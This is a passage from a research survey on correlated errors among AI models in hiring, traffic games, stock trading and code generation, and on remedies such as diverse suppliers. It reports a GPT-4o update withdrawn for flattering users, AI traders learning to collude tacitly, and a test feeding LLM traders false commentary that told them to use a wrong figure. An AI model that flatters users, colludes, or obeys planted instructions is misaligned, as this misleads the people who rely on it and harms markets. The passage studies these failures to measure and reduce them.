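Firms can also lose by using equally good tools on the same evidence, as the earlier hiring example from Ballestero and colleagues shows. Half of all applicants are highly productive, and two firms each have jobs for a quarter of the applicants. Everyone applies to both firms and is equally likely to prefer either. Each firm's AI agent scores applicants from either their CVs or their cover letters. The score is 1 for a highly productive applicant and 0 for anyone else, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors in CV scores are unrelated to those in cover letter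 scores.

If both agents read the CVs, they give each applicant the same score, and the firms fill their jobs by making offers to everyone who scores above 0.5. Sixty-nine percent of the highly productive applicants and 31 percent of the others score above 0.5, so 69 percent of hires are highly productive. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, each applicant has two chances to score well. More applicants would then clear a bar of 0.5 than there are jobs, so the firms raise it to about 1.05. Seventy-three percent of the highly productive applicants and 27 percent of the others clear the new bar at least once, so 73 percent of hires are highly productive. If both firms averaged the two sources, that share would reach 76 percent.

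The agents must choose different sources without consulting each other to get from 69 to 73 percent. Copies of one model were bad at differing from each other in the naming experiment, and even two agents that choose at random will pick the same source half the time.

### Who gains and who loses in a larger job market

Separate evaluations help firms more as the number of firms grows. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with more applicants than jobs, in which all firms value the same qualities but applicants prefer different firms. When firms evaluate people separately, an applicant gets a job if her highest score from any firm is above the cutoff. With many firms, almost everyone gets a lucky score from at least one, so luck matters little and the cutoff separates strong applicants from weak ones. As the number of firms grows without bound, only the best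 applicants get jobs, even if each firm's evaluation is poor. When all the firms share one evaluation, its mistakes remain however many firms there are.

This result requires extreme errors to be rare, as they are under a bell curve. Hedden and Raghavan point out that Peng and Garg later found the opposite when errors are occasionally enormous. An applicant's best score then mostly reflects one very large error, and with many firms, separate evaluation does no better than hiring at random.

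Applicants who get jobs tend to be happier with them when firms share an evaluation. A score high enough for one firm is high enough for all of them, so every successful applicant can choose her favourite firm. With separate evaluations, her only offer may come from a firm she likes much less. Sharing an evaluation hurts good applicants whom it underrates. They may get no job, though they would almost certainly have got one somewhere under separate evaluations.

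Extra applications also help applicants less when firms share an evaluation, because each one produces the same score. With separate evaluations, every application is another chance of a lucky score, which favours people who can apply to many firms. Firms then find it harder to tell a strong applicant from a persistent one, so they lose part of the advantage of separate evaluations if some people apply to many more firms than others.

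*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tests these predictions in simulated markets, using real résumés and the rankings that 20 language models gave them. Firms made their worst hires when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They made their best hires when each firm used what was then the latest model from one of five companies. These latest models made more correlated errors than randomly chosen models, but they were also more accurate, and the accuracy mattered more. As Peng and Garg predict, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model. Under that condition, applying to 30 firms instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job, whereas it multiplied the chance by about seven when firms ranked people at random.

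### Does sharing an algorithm shut more people out?

The most common objection to shared hiring algorithms concerns the people they reject. Kathleen Creel and several co-authors argue that if every employer uses the same algorithm, anyone it rejects is rejected by all of them, which they call systemic exclusion. Creel adds that the people shut out could reasonably object to the system if a cheap alternative would shut out fewer people, and suggests that firms add some randomness to their screening.

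The résumé study also measured how many applicants got no interviews. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, all 20 rejected about 20 percent of applicants. If the firms had picked applicants independently and at random, that figure would have been only about 0.3 percent.

Some of that 20 percent may result from good judgment rather than shared error. Twenty perfectly accurate models would all choose the same quarter of applicants and leave the other 75 percent without an interview. To find out how much of the exclusion is a mistake, a researcher would need to know how many of the excluded applicants were better than people who got interviews.

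Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A candidate one firm passes over may be next on the shared list and get the next job. Hedden and Raghavan see little value in an interview that doesn't lead to a job, except perhaps as practice or encouragement.

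They also consider whether sharing an algorithm makes an entire social group more likely to be excluded. A single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 algorithms are to share the same bias. But separate algorithms can leave a person jobless even if they all rank her second, because each firm may have a different favourite. If nothing is known about the algorithms' biases, each group is equally likely to be excluded under either system. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one is worse, because it is certain to exclude a whole group.

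The reply is convincing about how many people are left out, but only where the number of places is fixed. A lender can approve everyone above a certain score. If all lenders share a model, a good borrower whom it wrongly refuses can't get a loan anywhere, whereas independent models would rarely all refuse the same good borrower. Even with a fixed number of jobs, a shared algorithm can change who is left out, and Peng and Garg's results suggest that it will leave out more people whom a well-informed employer would have hired.

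Hedden and Raghavan also mention that firms sharing an algorithm may all pursue the same few candidates, so that some firms fail to hire anyone. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms in this position can do far better by accounting for the competition than by working down the algorithm's list.

### Competition as a pressure to vary

Competition can push users of the same AI tool to vary what they do with it. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models people who use AI to produce things like articles or advertisements and earn less when a rival produces something similar. Raghavan illustrates the problem with the word game Scattergories, in which players might have to name a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. Players who all answer "salmon" because their chatbots suggested it score nothing.

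Raghavan proves that stronger competition makes output more varied, but still less varied than would be best for the group. Suppose two writers use the same tool to choose between a topic worth 10 and a topic worth 6, and split the value if they choose the same one. When neither can gain by changing strategy, each chooses the more valuable topic 87.5 percent of the time, and together they earn 11.25 on average. They would earn 12.25 if each chose it 62.5 percent of the time. Both choose the more valuable topic too often because their own earnings don't reflect the audience the other writer loses.

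The best model for someone working alone may be the wrong one for a crowded market, since a less accurate model can suggest good answers that rivals overlook. Raghavan found this when language models played Scattergories. He also found that switching models changed the answers much more than rewording the prompt did. However, his theory assumes that users can make the tool give its most common answers less often, and know when to do so.

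### Fifty agents and two roads

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tests whether AI agents can spread out when they need to. In its game, 50 agents each choose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. If n of the N agents take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, and agents who chose by coin toss would average 60.8 minutes.

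All the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning mode turned off. Each received the rules, its own road choices and travel times from the past five days, and a daily message that was the same for everyone. Every agent was always instructed to consider how others might react to the same information. The researchers compared four versions of the message, with ten runs of each.

| Daily message | Average share on the busier road | Mean travel time |
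|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 73% | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 63% | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 96% | 95 minutes |

With no message, nearly all the agents changed road every day, so the crowd moved back and forth between the two. With the tip and the warning, they stayed on one crowded road. When 47 agents share a road, each takes about 95 minutes, and any one of them could cut its trip to 26 minutes if it alone switched roads. Hardly any did, even though they had experienced the slow trips themselves. The pattern persisted when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days.

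The agents seem to have expected others to follow the tip and crowd the empty road, so they avoided it. In one run, 89 percent of their written explanations mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, though such explanations may not reveal how a model chose. Because the agents all tried to avoid the crowd in the same way, they caused the crowding themselves. This can happen without a public signal. In the runs without a message, agents had only their own travel histories, but those on the slower road reacted to them alike and switched together.

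Travel was faster when the agents received different information. In groups of 20, travel averaged 71 minutes when everyone received the previous day's travel times and 95 minutes when everyone received the tip and warning. The average fell to 65 minutes when five agents received the tip and warning and the other 15 received the travel times, because the two sets of agents tended to choose different roads.

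### People on the same roads

People did much better than AI agents in the same game. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 participants, who played in 12 groups of 20 for 40 rounds and earned a larger bonus for shorter trips. Six groups saw the travel times and six saw the tip and warning. Trips in both sets averaged about 62 minutes, the same as if groups of that size had chosen by coin toss. Matching groups of AI agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the tip and warning.

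The people differed from one another much more than the agents did. Some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, while 98 of 100 agents that saw the warning took the less crowded road less than 10 percent of the time. This variety may have kept the human groups balanced, but the experiment didn't test that directly. The comparison is also imperfect because the agents played at a different time and had no money at stake.

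In another 24 groups, people shared the roads with AI agents, and everyone saw the tip and warning.

| Agents among the 20 drivers | Group mean | People's mean | Agents' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes |
| 10 | 61.9 minutes | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes |
| 15 | 71.0 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes |

The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With ten agents, this kept the group's average trip close to the ideal 60 minutes, but the agents' trips took about nine minutes longer than the people's. The group's average would not have shown that anyone who had sent an agent to drive for them was worse off.

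The lock-in depended heavily on the model. Adding the warning raised travel times by only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither locked onto one road. GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning mode on didn't lock in either, and its trips averaged 70 to 75 minutes with the warning. More reasoning doesn't reliably prevent lock-in, though. The newer GPT-6 Luna did not lock in without reasoning, but at its default reasoning setting it locked in even when it saw only the tip, and its trips averaged 92 minutes.

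The wording of the warning also mattered. One of two alternative versions produced only a partial effect, with an average of 83 minutes, and adding the previous day's travel times to the original warning reduced the average from 95 to 86 minutes. The instruction to think about other drivers' reactions may have encouraged agents to second-guess the tip. Ezaki and colleagues didn't mix different models in one group, so they couldn't test whether a mixed group would have spread out across the two roads.

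## Testing what happens when the shared source is wrong

The agents in the road game received accurate messages, but their trips were slow because they all reacted the same way. A group can also fail because the message is false, or because an update damages the base model its members run on. These common shocks may be so rare that the group's accuracy record includes none. An analyst therefore has to measure the group's fragility, the rise in collective error after a common shock, separately from its accuracy.

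### Why average accuracy doesn't reveal fragility

Suppose ten AI systems screen the same payments for fraud, and each is wrong 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten will almost never be wrong about the same payment. But if a shared fault causes two of those five percentage points, all ten will be wrong together on at least one payment in 50.

| | Independent errors | Two points from a shared fault |
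|---|---|---|
| Each system is wrong | 5% | 5% |
| At least six of the ten are wrong | 0.0003% | 2% |
| All ten are wrong | One payment in 10 trillion | 2% |

As with the house-price products, testing the systems one at a time won't show the difference. Testing them together on the same payments would reveal the fault, because the correlation between two systems' right-or-wrong marks would be 0.39 instead of zero. But this works only if the fault occurs during the test. If the fault affects every payment in one week out of 50 and none in the other 49, a test in an ordinary week will show an error rate of about 3 percent and no correlation.

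Systems that give numerical estimates are more fragile the more weight they put on the shared source. If the source shifts by δ and every system gives it a weight of w, every estimate shifts by wδ, and group error rises by w²δ² on average. The heat-pump firms with precise records gave the base model's forecast a weight of 1/9 when their reward depended only on accuracy, and 1/3 when it also depended on matching. Suppose a corrupted file adds 30,000 units to the forecast and nobody notices. The table shows the effect on a very large group of firms, with errors measured in tens of thousands of units and then squared.

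| | Reward for accuracy only | Reward for matching too |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average estimate | 3,300 units | 10,000 units |
| Group error before the shock | 0.012 | 0.111 |
| Group error after the shock | 0.123 | 1.111 |
| Fragility (the difference) | 0.111 | 1.000 |

The matching reward multiplies fragility by nine. But group error rises tenfold after the shock in both columns, so an analyst who reported only that ratio would rate the two groups as equally fragile.

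To estimate w for a real group, an analyst can give the systems an altered forecast and record how far their average answer moves. Alterations of several sizes are worth trying, because a system may reject an absurd forecast but accept a moderately wrong one.

### AI traders with true and false commentary

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in simulated stock markets. They first measured how similarly language models trade. Seven models answered each of 64 scenarios five times, and the researchers averaged the answers. The scenarios varied the gap between a share's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, the share's volatility and analysts' views. The researchers then estimated how strongly each model reacted to the price gap, subtracted that reaction, and correlated what was left between models. Reacting to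 the gap pushes the price towards fair value. The remainder covers everything else, such as chasing a trend or following an analyst.

Among the 21 pairs of models, more capable pairs had more strongly correlated remainders. This held whether Ross and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, or with ratings from people who compare chatbots' answers. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. The researchers estimated that averaging any number of such models could reduce the variance of the remainder from 0.021 to no less than 0.010. By the earlier formula for averages, this implies a correlation of about one half, or roughly two effective votes.

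The next experiment simulated 100 rounds of trading in one share. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest were "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The AI traders received the current and recent prices, their own holdings and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the share's true value. For all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as the proportion of AI traders increased.

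In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is the most capable of the three, but it placed the smallest orders for a given price gap, so it corrected the price more slowly.

Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader the same eight pieces of commentary in each round. In one version, the commentary was harmless and had no consistent direction. In the other, all eight contained a false claim that the fair-value estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and an instruction to use a lower figure. When the true value jumped to 120, a trader who believed the claim would think the share was worth less than 100 and might sell when it should buy.

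With harmless commentary, every order moved the price in the right direction. With false commentary, only 68 percent of Gemini's orders, 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's did. The pricing error grew as AI traders made up more of the market. When they made up all of it, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. The false commentary increased the error by even more than this, because AI traders with harmless commentary had priced the share more accurately than noise traders.

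### Weaknesses in the trading experiments

The link between capability and correlation is based on only seven models. Each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data. A standard regression that treats the pairs as independent will probably overstate the certainty of the result. The two measures of capability also conflict for some models. GPT-5.4-nano has the second-lowest MMLU-Pro score on the study's list but the third-highest rating from people.

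Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failures. Their evidence is thin. The study lists eight models, two from each of four companies, although the panel had seven. Any seven of those eight include only three pairs from the same company, which is too few to rule out a substantial effect of sharing a company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used a much larger regression and found that both accuracy and a shared company increased agreement on wrong answers.

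Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the remainders aren't necessarily errors either, because following an analyst's view can be sensible. More capable models may also be more consistent, which would raise the correlation even if they shared no more than before. For example, if two models have a common reaction with a variance of 1, and each adds random variation of its own with a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.5. If the variance of the random part falls to 0.25, the correlation rises to 0.8, but the shared variance, which averaging can't remove, is still 1. Ross and colleagues give a single figure for the shared variance, covering all the models together, so they haven't shown that it grows with capability.

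The false commentary was an unusually strong test because it told the traders which estimate to use. An agent that obeyed may have been following instructions rather than misjudging the evidence. A real market would include some investors with independent information who could profit by trading against the mistake, but this one had none. The researchers ran each version only three times.

Each market also contained only one AI model, so the experiment can't show whether a mix of models would have done better. The difference between 42 and 68 percent suggests that models differ in how readily they accept a false story, but all three made far more mistakes than before. The result is good evidence that a false input can turn a helpful group into a harmful one, but much weaker evidence of how much damage it would do in a real market.

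### When a cheap shared signal makes prices less informative

The traders in these simulations received their fair-value estimate for free. Real traders choose what information to buy, and Wang (2026) models that choice in *Shared Private Signal and Information Aggregation*. Each trader can buy an AI signal that has the same error for all its buyers, buy an independent signal, or buy nothing. All traders can also learn from the share price, which reflects what the others know.

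Wang measures how informative the price is with a formula that can be written as

(A + I)²/(A²v + z)

In the formula, A is how strongly AI users' trades respond to their signal, I is how strongly independent researchers' trades respond to theirs, v is the variance of the AI signal's error, and z is the variance of random changes in the supply of shares. The independent researchers' errors cancel out, so they don't appear. In the table, v and z are both 1, and the values of A and I are invented for illustration.

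| Change in the market | A | I | How informative the price is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the AI signal | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Uninformed traders start using it | 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Half of the independent researchers then switch to it | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

A cheap AI signal gives information to traders who had none, but it also draws others away from independent research, so more of the signal's error enters the market price. In Wang's model, these effects cancel out as long as some traders still buy nothing and others still buy independent signals. Once every trader buys a signal, each new AI user has switched from independent research. If the AI signal is also less precise than the independent one, making it cheaper makes the market price less informative.

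With a less precise AI signal, the same market can also settle into more than one stable mix of AI users and independent researchers, which Wang links to fragility. But when the AI signal is much more precise, cheaper independent research makes prices less informative by drawing traders away from the better source. The model is theoretical, and each trader buys at most one signal.

Because the AI signal's error enters the price, a common shock to the signal would also mislead traders who have never used AI. Adding more traders wouldn't necessarily remove the error. *Correlated Signals, Data-Vendor Market Structure, and Price Informativeness* (Lopez-Lira, 2026) presents another theoretical model, in which any shared error limits how informative prices can become. The company that sells the data decides how similar its customers' errors will be, and customers can't check this before they subscribe.

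### Evidence from real markets

Researchers can use ChatGPT's outages to study its influence on investors. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examines 21 unexpected outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It covers 2,340 stocks and compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

Private investors traded 5.6 percent less during the outages, which suggests that some of them relied on ChatGPT. Their opinions also seemed to diverge more, judging by trading volumes that ordinary market activity doesn't explain. Share prices moved together less. The strongest common pattern accounted for 11.4 percent of the variation in returns across the market during outages, compared with 17.0 percent at other times. The part of volatility that affects all stocks fell most.

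| Source of volatility | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Individual firms | −12.1% |
| Whole industries | −20.6% |
| The whole market | −27.5% |

The study also tests whether investors traded alike because they had all learned something true. When ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by private investors tended to be followed by a further brief fall in the price and then a rebound over the next few days. That pattern suggests overreaction, and it disappeared during outages.

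A 5.6 percent drop in private investors' trading seems too small to explain a fall of more than a quarter in market-wide volatility. Professional traders may also have been using ChatGPT, or the market may have happened to be calmer during the outages. The study has more than 1.5 million observations but only 21 outages, and all the stocks in an outage share the same market-wide conditions. The results did hold when days with major economic announcements were excluded.

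A more direct measure of one-sided trading, the imbalance between investors' buying and selling, also gave no clear result. If ChatGPT had been pushing investors to the same side of the market, the imbalance should have shrunk during outages. It didn't change significantly, but it became less steady. Xiaoxue He had no record of what investors asked ChatGPT or which accounts used it, and so couldn't connect particular advice to particular trades.

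Investors who use different chatbots may receive opposite advice about the same news. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave models from six companies the same 2023 and 2024 headlines about US firms and asked how each would affect the share price. The typical spread between the models' answers was 12 to 39 percent of the average answer, depending on the measure and the forecast period. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models predicted that the news would help the share price the next day and two predicted that it would hurt it. Two models that initially gave opposite predictions had each reversed theirs by the one-month forecast.

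The disagreement seems to have affected trading. When the spread between models rose by one standard deviation, abnormal trading volume rose 4.6 percent the next day, and returns were slightly lower over the rest of the week. The link with returns was 67 percent weaker during ChatGPT outages, so investors had probably been acting on the models' output.

The two studies are compatible if a chatbot brings its own users closer together but not the users of rival chatbots. Cheng and colleagues report that ChatGPT had about 60 percent of US chatbot users in 2025, so a single provider could still influence most of them at once. Their results don't establish that the models make independent errors, because comparing the models' answers with one another cancels any error they all share, just as comparing the heat-pump firms' records did.

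Evidence that models agree about share prices can be equally hard to interpret. In *AI and Financial Fragility*, McClellan (2025) found that the share-price predictions of eight models from the United States, Europe and China were positively correlated, especially over short periods. But models that predict a share's price are likely to start from its recent price, so their predictions would probably be correlated even if they had nothing else in common. McClellan didn't measure the predictions' accuracy.

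AI traders can also behave alike without any shared mistake. In simulations, Dou (2025) finds that AI traders with private information can learn to keep their profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intent to collude. In some conditions, they respond to price movements in ways that discourage competition. In others, a bias in how they learn leads them to discard some strategies too readily. Prices become less efficient in both cases, and giving the traders more accurate information wouldn't necessarily help.

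### Outages, faulty updates and corrupted data

False commentary reaches AI systems through their inputs, but a common shock can also come from the company that runs a model, a change to the model, or its training data.

**Provider outages**, such as the 21 ChatGPT failures, are the best documented of these. Investors who lost access to ChatGPT could still trade without it, but a bank that needed a model to approve payments might have to stop processing them. Liz Oakes of the Bank of England has warned that an outage can leave firms short of cash by disrupting payments or preventing firms from posting collateral. The industry body UK Finance says a provider could cause similar disruption by shutting down a shared service as a precaution. An analyst measuring fragility should therefore count decisions that were never made as well as wrong ones.

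Faulty updates can affect many firms within hours. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, cites it as an example of a repair that causes disruption (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*). CrowdStrike's product was ordinary software, but AI models can fail in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too eager to flatter and agree with users. Anyone who compared several products built on the updated model could have mistaken their shared flattery for independent support.

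Training data can be corrupted accidentally or deliberately. The faulty European Parliament transcripts are probably an accidental case, although the speech recognition models may instead have picked up the transcribers' errors by being tuned to the benchmark. There appears to be no public record of an attacker corrupting the training data of a base model that financial firms widely use. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, does list such attacks among the incidents that authorities could count.

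Accidents and attacks can do the same damage, but they differ in how likely they are. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, treats a bad update as a common shock that arrives at random, and shows that adding more agents built on the same model doesn't dilute it. But an attacker can choose the target and the moment. If an attack on a base model costs $1 million to prepare and yields $50,000 from each firm that uses the model, it loses money if ten firms use it but makes $4 million if 100 do. A popular model is therefore a more attractive target, even if it is no easier to attack. The paper's numerical values are illustrative, so it doesn't show how likely such attacks are.

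### What financial authorities have said

Authorities know more about which providers firms use than about what would happen if a widely used model were wrong. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common suppliers in each category accounted for 44 percent of the model providers that firms named, 73 percent of the cloud providers and 33 percent of the data providers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*.

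In October 2025 the FSB reported that there was still little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affected markets. But few of the authorities it surveyed were collecting data on the question, and they had no direct measures, such as stress test results, so the lack of evidence was only slightly reassuring. In place of direct measures, the FSB suggested counting how many financial institutions use each popular pre-trained model. This would show what the institutions share, but not how far their errors coincide.

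The Bank of England publicly expressed more concern about AI over the following year. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that in October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hall warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder for investors to find trading partners. His first statement described current conditions, while his second described what could happen.

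Between those statements, Breeden urged authorities to put a higher probability on disruption that hits many firms at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, then warned that advances in AI were deepening links across the financial system "through common technologies and providers". The report also describes growing links from the financing of AI investment, which is a separate risk because investors can lose money on AI companies even if every model works correctly.

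The committee still considers the use of AI agents limited in the most important financial functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It also recognises that agents could speed up withdrawals and investment sales even if each agent works as intended. A survey published in October 2026 asked financial firms how much freedom they give their agents.

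| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| To act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| To act with broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures count firms, so they don't show how much money the agents control. A few large firms whose agents run on the same model could matter more than hundreds of small ones.

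International bodies have concentrated on whether providers can keep operating. The FSB's draft guidance of June 2026 covers supply chains and dependence on a few suppliers, but Linklaters, a law firm, notes that it isn't mandatory. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, called for critical outside providers to be more resilient, mainly because of the threat of cyberattacks (FSB (2026)). A provider that meets that standard and never has an outage can still give every customer the same wrong answer.

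The Bank of England is using simulations to study that second problem. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It said its tests would focus on herding that could worsen a market fall. In Project Logos, which it runs with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, AI agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The researchers want to learn which features of the agents' design lead to herding. They could also measure fragility directly by giving all the agents the same false signal and comparing prices with those from an otherwise identical run without it.

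## Choosing a remedy and counting its cost

A remedy for one fault can be useless or harmful for another. Adding a second company's model may reduce an inherited error, but it won't stop firms from relying too heavily on a forecast they all see. The table lists the main remedies, their drawbacks, and how an analyst could tell that each isn't working.

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost | Sign of failure |
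|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | Several suppliers | Some models are worse than the best one | The models still give the same wrong answers |
| Inherited error | Training models to err differently | More computing, sometimes less accuracy | All the models still fail on the same cases |
| Inherited error | Checks that use no language model | Staff time and delay | Later outcomes reveal errors that the check passed |
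| Excess weight on a shared signal | Rewards for accuracy only | Waiting for true outcomes | An altered forecast moves the answers as far as before |
| Excess weight on a shared signal | Telling only part of the group | Less accurate answers from the rest | The uninformed firms' answers follow the forecast |
| Crowding | Deliberate randomness | Some agents take worse options | One option stays crowded |

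### Lessons from separately written programs

Engineers tried the first remedy long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and explains that cost was a major obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one.

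Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two early uses of the technique. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways compared two signalling programs near Gothenburg and turned the lights red when they disagreed. Both designs depend on the programs rarely making the same mistake, because comparing outputs cannot detect an error when both are wrong in the same way.

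To test that assumption, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, such as checking only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line.

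Some supporters of the method objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements. The researchers had originally concluded only that voting may work less well than it would if errors were independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the same specification. Of 69 combinations of coding software, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the next million tests, compared with 115 expected. Many made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

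Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, but if the failures had been independent, groups of three would have averaged only about 0.3. Ron and colleagues also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. Of those, 10,296 contained at least two programs that never failed when run individually, so they would always outvote any error by the third. This is useful to a buyer who can't tell which programs are flawless, but it is weak evidence about whether the flawed ones fail independently.

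Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on 224 programming problems and 12 models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They found that a vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. Failures coincided most on extreme inputs, such as the largest the problem allowed, where a backup is likely to matter most.

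Testing can't settle the question for systems that must almost never fail, as Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 cases. If their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 10 billion cases. Even if they fail together a thousand times as often, once in 10 million cases, a million tests would have a 90 percent chance of showing no joint failure.

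### Choosing suppliers by how they fail

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much a second supplier helps with questions about popular misconceptions. The average error correlation was 0.68 among copies of the same small model and 0.40 among models from different families. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes, and a mixed group of ten to about 2.2.

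A firm with only one model can give its copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. This reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Running the copies at a range of temperatures reduced it about as much, but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Roles may work less well on other tasks, since prompts had little effect in the programming study.

The gain from several suppliers can also be much smaller. Spiro estimates that three companies' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.77, are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. The formula for effective votes gives only 1.2 for three such models, and a maximum of 1.3 for any number of them. The luck that all forecasters share inflates that correlation, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* similarly concludes from different data that using several models is "not a panacea".

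Buyers who combine models can get more reliable answers by choosing ones that differ. Tieman and Markou used models' answers to open-ended prompts to estimate how differently the models generate text, which requires no answer key. Groups of five models chosen to be diverse on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) also finds that choosing models that complement one another is more reliable than common rules of thumb, which worked only in narrow conditions.

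A model's score on its own is a poor guide to how much it contributes to a group. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, measured each model's contribution by removing it and recording how far the group's performance fell. In 12 of 15 settings, the size of that drop had no significant relationship with the model's performance alone. A firm can run the same test on its own panel, but it should remove pairs of models as well as single ones. If two models are near-copies, removing either one changes little, even if the group depends on information that both provide.

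### Training models to err differently

Some common training methods make errors more alike. Developers often finish a model by training it to favour whichever of two answers people or another model preferred. Begin and colleagues compared a large model before and after this step. The error correlation between its copies rose from 0.47 to 0.75, and its accuracy rose from 68 to 78 percent. A buyer who chose the earlier version for its variety would give up ten percentage points of accuracy.

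Feng and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their model answered questions alongside three fixed partners, and its reward depended on whether the group's final answer was right. Across 24 combinations of task and collaboration method, this training produced the best group member in 21, and it raised the group's score by an average of 4.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the collaboration method. Rewarding the model for its own answers sometimes made it better alone but made the group worse. Group-based training takes a lot of computation because every training attempt requires running the partners too. The results also don't prove that the model's errors became more independent, since it may have learned to explain itself better or to defer to a stronger partner.

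Mishra, Aubakirov and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, rewarded small models partly for reasoning differently from one another. After training, at least one of a pair solved 92 percent of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75 percent for a model trained alone. But when the two disagreed, a user without the answers wouldn't know which to believe. A more informative test used three models on competition problems. At least one model was right on 82.6 percent of the problems, and a majority vote was right on 81.2 percent. Voting therefore lost little, but no model found the answer on about 17 percent of the problems, so a large shared weakness remained.

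### Checks that don't rest on a language model

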